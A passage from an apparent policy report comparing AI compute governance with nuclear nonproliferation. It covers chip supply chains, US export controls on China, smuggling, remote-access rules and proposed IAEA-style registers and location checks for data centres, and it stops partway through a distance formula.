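Hatz's sample favours the comparison because she included only works that engage with a nuclear case and draw recommendations from it, which left out writers who dismiss the comparison in a page or two. Her count therefore cannot show how many experts find it useful. Her distinction does help show where the objections apply. The differences between AI and nuclear technology matter little when the comparison serves as a warning or widens the options, but they matter a great deal when the aim is to limit the number of AI builders by controlling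 an input. Sastry and colleagues, who make the most detailed case for governing compute, recognise this. They borrow the logic of controlling an input rather than the whole nuclear system, and they note that chips, which are not radioactive, are harder to detect than uranium.

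## Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Fissile material is an excludable input, meaning one that a technology requires and that its holders can deny to others. Most people who want a system like nuclear nonproliferation for AI think chips are the closest equivalent.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares chips with the data, algorithms and skilled people that a developer also needs. Published data and algorithms are hard to control, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict an encryption method called RSA. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can unplug it, and while it runs one person's calculation nobody else can use that capacity. Even hackers who break into a data centre lose access once the operator notices them.

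Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model to enriching uranium. Enrichment turns uranium ore into reactor fuel or weapon material, and training turns data into a model that may be harmless or dangerous. They acknowledge that in this comparison the chip corresponds to a centrifuge and the data centre to an enrichment plant. Hendrycks and colleagues do not distinguish equipment from material in this way when they compare advanced chips to enriched uranium. A state that acquires enough enriched uranium has the hardest part of a bomb, but a state that acquires chips has only some of what it needs to produce a model. It still needs engineers, data and electricity, though it can use the chips again for the next model.

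### The supply chain

The most advanced chips are made with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without them, but much less efficiently.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses these machines to make chips that other companies have designed. Counterpoint Research put its share of contract chipmaking revenue at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72 percent a year earlier (Lahiri 2026, *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*). TrendForce put it at 72.5 percent for the second quarter (Focus Taiwan 2026, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*). Both figures cover every kind of contract chipmaking,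 including phone chips, and they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. Sastry and colleagues put its 2020 share at about 90 percent for the most advanced processes of the time.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to speed up its access to data. Only three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make it in quantity. Their market shares are changing quickly. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports that SK hynix's share of revenue fell from 58 to 50 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Samsung's rose from 21 to 33. It also reports an estimate by the bank Bernstein, based on South Korean export statistics, that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts Micron's second-quarter share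 at 18 percent.

Nvidia designs most of the processors and sells the finished product. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, at more than 90 percent, but their sources date from 2021 to 2023. Its share of all AI chips may be lower, because cloud companies also commission chips of their own design.

| Stage | Suppliers | Share | Period |
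|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 2024 |
| Contract chipmaking of all kinds | TSMC / Samsung / SMIC (China) | 75% / 6.4% / 5% | third quarter 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix / Samsung / Micron | 50% / 33% / 18% (rounded) | second quarter 2026 |
| Design of data-centre graphics processors | Nvidia | over 90% | 2021–2023 |

This supply chain is more concentrated than the trade in nuclear equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI chain. Commercial uranium enrichment is also concentrated, with four companies (Rosatom, Urenco, Orano and China's CNNC) doing nearly all of it.

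Concentrated supply makes denial easier because one government can act alone. If the Netherlands stops ASML from selling a machine, the buyer has no other supplier, whereas a nuclear exporter that refuses a sale has to rely on other exporters to refuse too. The United States may also gain more direct control over chipmaking, because TSMC has committed $265 billion to expanding there and its Arizona plant already makes Nvidia chips.

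### Does AI need the compute?

Control over chips matters only if developers need large numbers of them. Sastry and colleagues report that a model's average error at predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve as developers increase compute, data and model size together. They add that the curve is less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can appear suddenly. The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010.

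Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the correlation between a model's training compute and its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because models trained with more compute are usually newer, so they also benefit from better algorithms, and they usually come from richer companies, which can hire better engineers. Developers can also use compute after training to run a smaller model many times on the same question and select the best answer, which sometimes matches a larger model's performance. Training compute then understates what the smaller model can do, although the repeated runs also need chips.

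Later papers mostly accept that compute matters and consider how long a given amount will remain necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls compute necessary and excludable, but warns that the kinds of compute that matter could change. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the objection that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. It argues that developers with the most compute are very likely to stay ahead even as everyone's algorithms improve.

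Compute is a fairly good guide to which developers are ahead at a given time, but a poor guide to how much of it a latecomer will need to reach the same level later. Developers were still spending heavily on compute in 2026. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported that demand for AI servers had filled two of TSMC's most advanced types of production line. This spending shows what developers believe will work, but not what is strictly necessary.

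### 29,000 chips and 25 kilograms

How many chips would a builder need? Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that regulators have used as a threshold for the largest models. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that speed. Over 100 days, each chip contributes:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

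Dividing 10²⁶ by this amount gives about 29,000 chips.

The nearest nuclear equivalent is the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. As metal, it would fit in a 1.5-litre bottle. The figure is a planning value, but the amount a bomb actually needs is close to it, because in a small lump of uranium too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another nucleus, and the reaction dies out. A designer can reduce the amount by compressing the metal or surrounding it with material that reflects neutrons back, but only within limits. Cochran's group estimated that an unskilled designer would need only twice as much plutonium for a bomb as a highly skilled one.

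Nothing comparable fixes the number of chips needed. A developer training for a year instead of 100 days would need about 8,000. Training in 100 days would take about 7,200 chips if they were four times as fast, or about 2,900 if the algorithm needed a tenth of the calculation. Combining all three changes would reduce the number to about 200. The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is also a regulator's choice, and crossing it does not in itself make a model dangerous. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such thresholds at least once a year.

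The large number does help inspectors in one way, by making small errors matter less. If they lose track of 1 percent of the chips in a data centre of 100,000, the missing 1,000 would take about eight years to complete the training run in the example. The same 1 percent error at Cochran's pilot reprocessing plant would hide a significant quantity of plutonium.

### Counting chips and finding them

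Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material because each is a separate item with a known speed and memory. As with fuel assemblies, the number on site should match the records exactly.

Deciding which chips to count is harder. Uranium-235 is the same everywhere, but a regulator has to choose how powerful a chip must be for the rules to apply and update that threshold as chips improve. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes such definitions as imperfect but workable. It cites as evidence that after the United States tightened its definition in October 2023, buyers who had been legally getting around the rules turned to smuggling.

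Smuggled chips are difficult to find because they give off no radiation for customs detectors to pick up, and inspectors cannot swab walls for traces of them as they can for nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this first among the limits of the nuclear comparison. The difference is somewhat smaller for highly enriched uranium, which is only weakly radioactive and which smugglers can shield with lead.

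But a large training run is much easier to find than a secret enrichment plant. According to Sastry and colleagues, a typical server holds eight chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts. The 29,000 chips in the example would draw about 37 megawatts, before cooling and networking. By Miller's estimate, a centrifuge plant that could produce 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year would need less than 0.1 megawatts. A run of this size also needs large buildings, cooling equipment and a major electricity connection, all of which leave traces. Sastry and colleagues caution that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one does not reveal what its chips are calculating. A developer who found a way to spread the work over many small sites would also be harder to detect.

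### Ageing, substitutes and civilian demand

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so uranium enriched in 1945 could still be used in a bomb. Operators usually replace AI chips after several years, when they fail or when newer ones do the same work with less electricity. A stockpile of chips therefore loses value, and a country that cannot buy new ones will tend to fall behind. But an old chip that still works is as fast as when it was new, and a government with an urgent military purpose may accept the higher electricity bill. Ageing therefore helps a policy of keeping rivals behind the frontier much more than a policy of denying everyone a particular capability.

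A bomb-maker without uranium can use plutonium but has few other options, whereas an AI developer without advanced chips can use a larger number of slower ones, train for longer or rent computing time from a cloud company. If it can copy another developer's weights, it can skip most of the training. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* judges that training across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible, which would allow governments to concentrate on data centres. Rental can also be controlled, because a cloud company can refuse a customer.

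Civilian demand is the sharpest difference between chips and fissile material. An article by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says that power reactors can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, which is why the United States can help nearly 50 countries with nuclear energy while aiming to prevent proliferation. The article also says that enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. This is slightly overstated, since France reprocesses spent fuel to make new fuel for its reactors, but most countries can give up both processes and still have nuclear power.

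States could not give up AI chips and still have modern AI services, because the same chips train models, answer customers' questions and run scientific software. Most of that work is not training. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates by Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of the two companies' AI workloads. Restricting highly enriched uranium inconveniences a few research reactors and naval programmes, whereas restricting advanced chips interferes with a very large commercial market whose suppliers and customers have strong reasons to resist.

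### Whether AI has an excludable input

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They accept that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate their markets today, but expect Chinese companies to catch up in time. They also point out that slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading quickly and that smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite the controls. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and if adding compute stops producing rapid breakthroughs, as OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever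 fears, even the most advanced models may not need the best chips.

They also argue that many users do not need frontier models. If freely available models that trail the leaders are good enough for most business, criminal and military work, governments have much less reason to accumulate the chips that a cartel would withhold.

Part of this dispute is about what "excludable" means. When Sastry and colleagues call chips excludable, they mean that whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, which is plainly true. Horowitz and Kahn mean that outsiders can neither make their own chips nor do without them, which is true at most temporarily and for the largest training runs.

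How long the lead over China's chipmakers will last is uncertain. UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026) reported that China's three largest contract chipmakers had about 8.5 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7 percent in 2022. The lead was not shrinking by that measure, but revenue share is a poor measure of technical progress because sales of expensive AI chips have increased TSMC's share.

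The contrast with nuclear technology is also less stark than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. Uranium ore is fairly common, and North Korea mines its own, though they say that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Turning ore into bomb material is harder, but several determined states learned to do it. Nuclear controls, like chip controls, therefore delay a determined state. The more important difference is that a country starting today needs about as much fissile material for its first bomb as the United States did in 1945, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year.

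Both sides accept that controls on chips can delay others. Horowitz and Kahn write that export controls give a country "a window of time" before competitors catch up, and that the policy question is how to use it. Sastry and colleagues likewise think that controls may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, but not whether it spreads, and they want governments to use the delay to prepare. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is more optimistic. It argues that governing the frontier as it moves will probably be enough, because the developers with the most compute will have used better models to build countermeasures by the time others reach a dangerous capability.

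A temporary chokepoint is most useful if the danger appears first in the largest systems. Governments that fear losing control of AI could use it to find the few developers whose systems matter most. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts their number at 5 to 10 large companies. The chokepoint would do less to stop a terrorist group that can get what it needs from an older model. Delaying such a group protects people only if defenders use the time to develop vaccines and repair software, and if the companies and governments with the most compute share what they build.

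## What export controls on chips have achieved

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are by far the largest attempt by any government to deny AI developers an input, so they are the best available test of whether the nuclear approach can work for AI. The test is imperfect because American officials wanted to slow a military rival and keep their own industry ahead, rather than keep the number of AI builders small.

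### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or computers containing them. They also needed one to equip Chinese factories that make logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below. These numbers label generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are more advanced. BIS said it would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case on foreign-owned ones. The rules also applied to some chips made abroad with American technology, including much of what TSMC produces.

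The official reasons for the controls were mainly military. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cites advanced weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), faster and more accurate military decisions, and human rights abuses. In the rule, BIS (2022) also cited China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. That helps explain why the United States restricted sales to all of China, not only its military.

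At first BIS defined restricted chips by both their calculating speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but had slower connections, and sold them to China legally for about a year. In 2023 BIS closed that gap by dropping connection speed from the definition (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*). It also limited performance density, or calculating power per unit of chip area, so that a manufacturer could not instead sell several smaller chips that each fell below the threshold. Chinese companies could also get round the rules by buying through foreign subsidiaries, so BIS required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company operated.

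Regulators measure a chip's speed as total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The main threshold for export controls since 2022 has been 4,800.

| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
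|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | Only with a licence, from October 2022 |
| H100 | about 16,000 | Only with a licence, from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 16,000, with slower connections | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | Yes, until April 2025; then only with a licence |
| H200 | about 16,000, with faster memory than the H100 | BIS normally refused until January 2026; then case by case |

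Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules. It calculates more slowly than the H100 but has faster memory, and inference, the use of finished models, often depends more on memory than on calculating speed. A single threshold therefore restricted training much more than inference. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, its list of foreign buyers that need a licence for goods others can buy freely.

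### A worldwide system that lasted four months

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the rule that came closest to a nuclear-style system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*, the rule exempted 18 allies from the restrictions, capped chip exports to about 120 other countries and barred exports to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models.

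BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives reasons for the controls beyond concern about the Chinese army. BIS expected better models to help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance, and it also wanted the United States to keep its technological lead. These concerns are about people misusing AI or a rival getting ahead, and none depends on an AI system acting on its own.

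The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to "second-tier status". The same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

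Nobody knows how the cap on chip exports to most of the world would have worked, but its quick withdrawal shows how much such a system depends on one government's politics. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also divides countries into classes, but its parties agreed to the division, and no single member can abolish it.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump said that it would take 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and they discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

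On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20, in return for a 25 percent share for the government. BIS turned this into a rule the next month. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

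Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers also had to screen their own customers so that prohibited users could not reach the chips remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a BIS statement that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who keep using American chips have less reason to build on Chinese ones.

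In July 2026 Kessler testified that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", although American rules no longer amounted to a ban. The licence conditions may have deterred some buyers, but China had also discouraged purchases of American chips before, as it did with the H20. Low legal sales therefore do not measure how much the United States is denying China.

### Renting chips abroad

The October 2023 rules stopped Chinese companies from buying restricted chips through subsidiaries abroad, but did not clearly stop them from renting time on chips owned by others. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies, as companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China. The trade appeared to be legal. BIS had earlier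 advised that providing computing power was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, and is in force in December, changes this. Its purpose, according to BIS (2026), is to ensure that companies cannot get round the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

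- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. Linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already served such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand join the countries for which exporters need licences, with an exception for American companies operating there.
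- BIS formally removes most of the January 2025 rule, including the control on model weights.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that twelve million units equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The 10²⁶ FLOP training run discussed earlier would take more than ten years on that many chips, so the threshold is low enough to stop a developer from renting a frontier training run in one place. A customer could still rent smaller amounts from several operators whose data centres are not linked. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on operators knowing what their customers are doing and reporting it honestly.

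The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited Chinese developers from renting export-controlled chips remotely. Lawyers dispute this, and BIS itself had asked Congress to extend its authority to remote access. Either way, for about three years Chinese developers were able to rent chips that export controls barred them from buying.

Early evidence suggests that the rentals were substantial. About two weeks after the rule, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, estimated that companies had since delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is one firm's estimate, and some of the delayed business may resume under licence.

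### Smuggling and prosecutions

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because nobody counts the chips after their sale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

SemiAnalysis gives a much higher total, saying its data shows that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is about 1.2 million chips if a typical eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts. The number would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling or newer chips that use more power. The two estimates cover different periods, so both could be roughly right. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity of nuclear material, whereas plausible totals for chips smuggled in a single year differ by a factor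 of ten or more.

The cases American prosecutors have brought account for a small part of such totals. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They allege the group set out dummy servers for auditors to inspect, a trick IAEA inspectors also have to guard against with nuclear fuel.

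Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and the most prominent suspect, has not faced charges and denies sending Nvidia chips to China. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* reported that the company's assets grew about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion. Singapore says it is investigating. Democrats in the House of Representatives have asked for records of how American officials handled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

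BIS can check on foreign buyers only if their governments cooperate. Since 2022, BIS has put a buyer on a warning list when its government blocks a check for 60 days, and after another 60 days it can move the buyer to the Entity List. The possible penalty, losing access to American technology, is stronger than any the IAEA can impose by itself. But BIS visits particular customers, whereas the IAEA keeps accounts of all the declared material in a country. Some officials and researchers want chips to report their own location, which would make it easier to keep similar accounts of chips.

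### China's own chips

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It prints fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and produces more defective chips. SMIC still used this method to make the 7-nanometre processor in a phone that Huawei released in August 2023, although the American rules had aimed to prevent production of chips that advanced.

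Huawei's output of AI chips was still small two years later. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Nvidia sold several million in the same year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. These totals overstate what Chinese factories can make, because TSMC made some of the components. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for companies that passed them to Huawei. Each 910C uses two of these dies. High-bandwidth memory also limits Huawei's output, since its main makers are South Korean or American.

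China's share of the world's compute is smaller than its share of the world economy. In a dataset of about 500 large AI computing clusters compiled by the research group Epoch AI, the United States held about 75 percent of the combined performance in early 2025 and China about 15 percent. Epoch estimated that its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners publish less about their clusters than they used to. The figures are based on where a cluster is located, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian.

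Chinese AI developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge partly to its having been trained with less compute than the leading American models. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. These statements could be excuses or appeals for state support, but companies that want to attract customers have little to gain from admitting that their models are weaker.

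### Compared with nuclear suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the American chip controls both withhold equipment through export licences, but they differ most in what a buyer can do to qualify. A country without nuclear weapons can usually buy reactors and fuel if it accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. A Chinese company has had no comparable way to earn access to the best chips, because the rules depend on where it or its parent is headquartered. The H200 conditions, which included testing and customer screening, were a small step towards conditional supply.

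Russia and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group because they too prefer a world with few nuclear powers. But China has no reason to join the chip controls, since it is both their target and the country most likely to become a rival supplier. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, after American pressure. If allies hesitate, the United States can apply its own rules to foreign products made with American technology, a power that no nuclear supplier has to the same degree.

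Denying exports encouraged substitutes in the nuclear case too. After India's 1974 test, Canada stopped helping to build a power reactor in Rajasthan, and Indian engineers finished it themselves and went on to build more. Also in 1974, the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because its plants were fully booked, which strengthened the case for European governments to build their own. But those substitutes took years, and the Indian reactors were costly. Suppliers who can still sell on good terms also have some influence over what their customers build, which is the argument Kessler made for the H200.

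### Did the controls slow China down?

Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese companies have spent heavily on smuggling chips and renting them abroad, which they would have had little reason to do if Huawei could supply what they needed. China also has a much smaller share of the world's compute than its engineers and money would otherwise support, and its leading developers complain of the shortage. Restrictions on chipmaking machines probably did more than restrictions on chips, because a lithography machine could make chips for years, while a smuggled chip adds only itself to China's supply.

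To show that the controls worked, supporters would have to compare China's position with what it would have been without them. The lag of Chinese models behind American ones is not enough evidence, because it predates the October 2022 controls and has several causes. Supporters would also have to show that the chip shortage affected the Chinese armed forces, which were the official target. An army that needs a few thousand chips for planning or surveillance could get them through smuggling on a scale too small to matter to the country's AI companies. The record is weaker still if the goal is nonproliferation, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies have continued to build advanced models, although the controls may have slowed them.

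Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei something Chinese industrial policy had not, a large home market without its strongest competitor. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and he called the controls a failure. Nvidia was losing sales, so he was not a neutral judge, but the fall in its share is what one would expect if buyers were switching. Critics add that scarcity pushed DeepSeek to train its models more efficiently, although developers with plenty of chips also want to cut costs. The worst outcome for the United States would be a Chinese industry good enough to export, because other countries could then buy chips without American conditions. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got around nuclear controls in a similar way. He had helped his country build centrifuges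 from stolen European designs, and he sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Critics who say the controls sped up China's chip industry would have to show that it would have grown more slowly if American chips had stayed on sale. That is doubtful, because China set up a state investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. The H200 is a partial test, since the United States reopened the market to this powerful chip and sales remained minimal. If the Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips whatever the United States allows, relaxing the controls will not slow the development of Chinese substitutes. Critics can reply that the 2022 rules and the reversals over the H20 convinced the government that American supply was unreliable. Huawei's actual output in 2026, the share of its chips that are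 usable, and any large sales outside China would be better evidence than either side has offered so far.

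## Inspecting data centres the way nuclear plants are inspected

Export controls limit who can buy AI chips. A government that fears losing control of AI also needs to know how owners, including companies in its own country, use their chips, so it needs something closer to IAEA inspections. The agency's inspectors learn from each state where its nuclear material is, count it, confirm that it stays in peaceful use and look for secret sites. Researchers have proposed an AI counterpart to each task, but some of the methods are still only designs.

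| Task | What the IAEA uses | Proposed for AI | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring sites | States' reports on their plants and material | A register of chips and data centres | Drafted; needs no new technology |
| Counting | Item counts, seals, cameras | The same, plus checks on each chip's location | Seals and cameras in routine nuclear use; location checks demonstrated |
| Confirming use | Measurements, samples, operators' records | Power and network monitoring, repeating declared calculations, chips that log their own work | Mostly designs; some components on sale |
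| Finding hidden sites | Dust samples, satellite images, intelligence tips | Satellite images, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence | Exists; unproven against small data centres |

### The nuclear record

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how often inspectors had missed cheating. He found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under full IAEA safeguards. But those safeguards failed to reveal the secret sites where Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria pursued weapons. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, has a better but shorter record. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it, which Iran denies, and the IAEA did discover undeclared nuclear work there. The checks are also slow. In its report for 2021, the agency was still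 looking into possible undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted the protocol.

The early safeguards missed secret sites because they were not designed to find them. According to the historians Baker cites, negotiators in the early 1970s expected intelligence agencies to notice secret plants and doubted that many states could master every step of making bomb material. They also thought governments would never give inspectors unrestricted access. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would likewise leave secret ones uninspected.

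Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic about inspecting AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. He thinks inspectors would face problems no worse than those they managed in the nuclear case if governments prepare. Governments would need to find ways to check chips without exposing the owner's code and data, and to start with a modest system that they could strengthen later, as the IAEA did when it began with research reactors. New START offers a precedent for protecting secrets, since American and Russian inspectors counted warheads hidden beneath soft covers. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards. He did the work as a contractor for OpenAI, which would be among the companies inspected.

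### A register of chips

The most detailed scheme for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI. Each member would have 120 days to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A register would list each cluster's location and the type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. Members would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

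Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is practical because few factories make them.

A register needs no new technology. Inspectors could also borrow equipment from the IAEA, which already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place, all designed to show whether anyone has tampered with them. Starting the register would be difficult, because the IAEA's bookkeeping begins with a known stock, whereas nobody has a full count of the AI chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that governments cannot solve this by tracking only new chips, because a hidden stock of old chips could still train a dangerous model even if new chips soon outnumbered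 the old ones.

### Timing a chip's reply

Inspectors also need to know that chips have not moved between visits. A chip could report its position by GPS, but satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. They are also easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by a think tank on AI policy, cites an experiment in which researchers did so with about $200 of equipment. It recommends timing instead, which works as follows:

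1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The time covers the journey in both directions, so:

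maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

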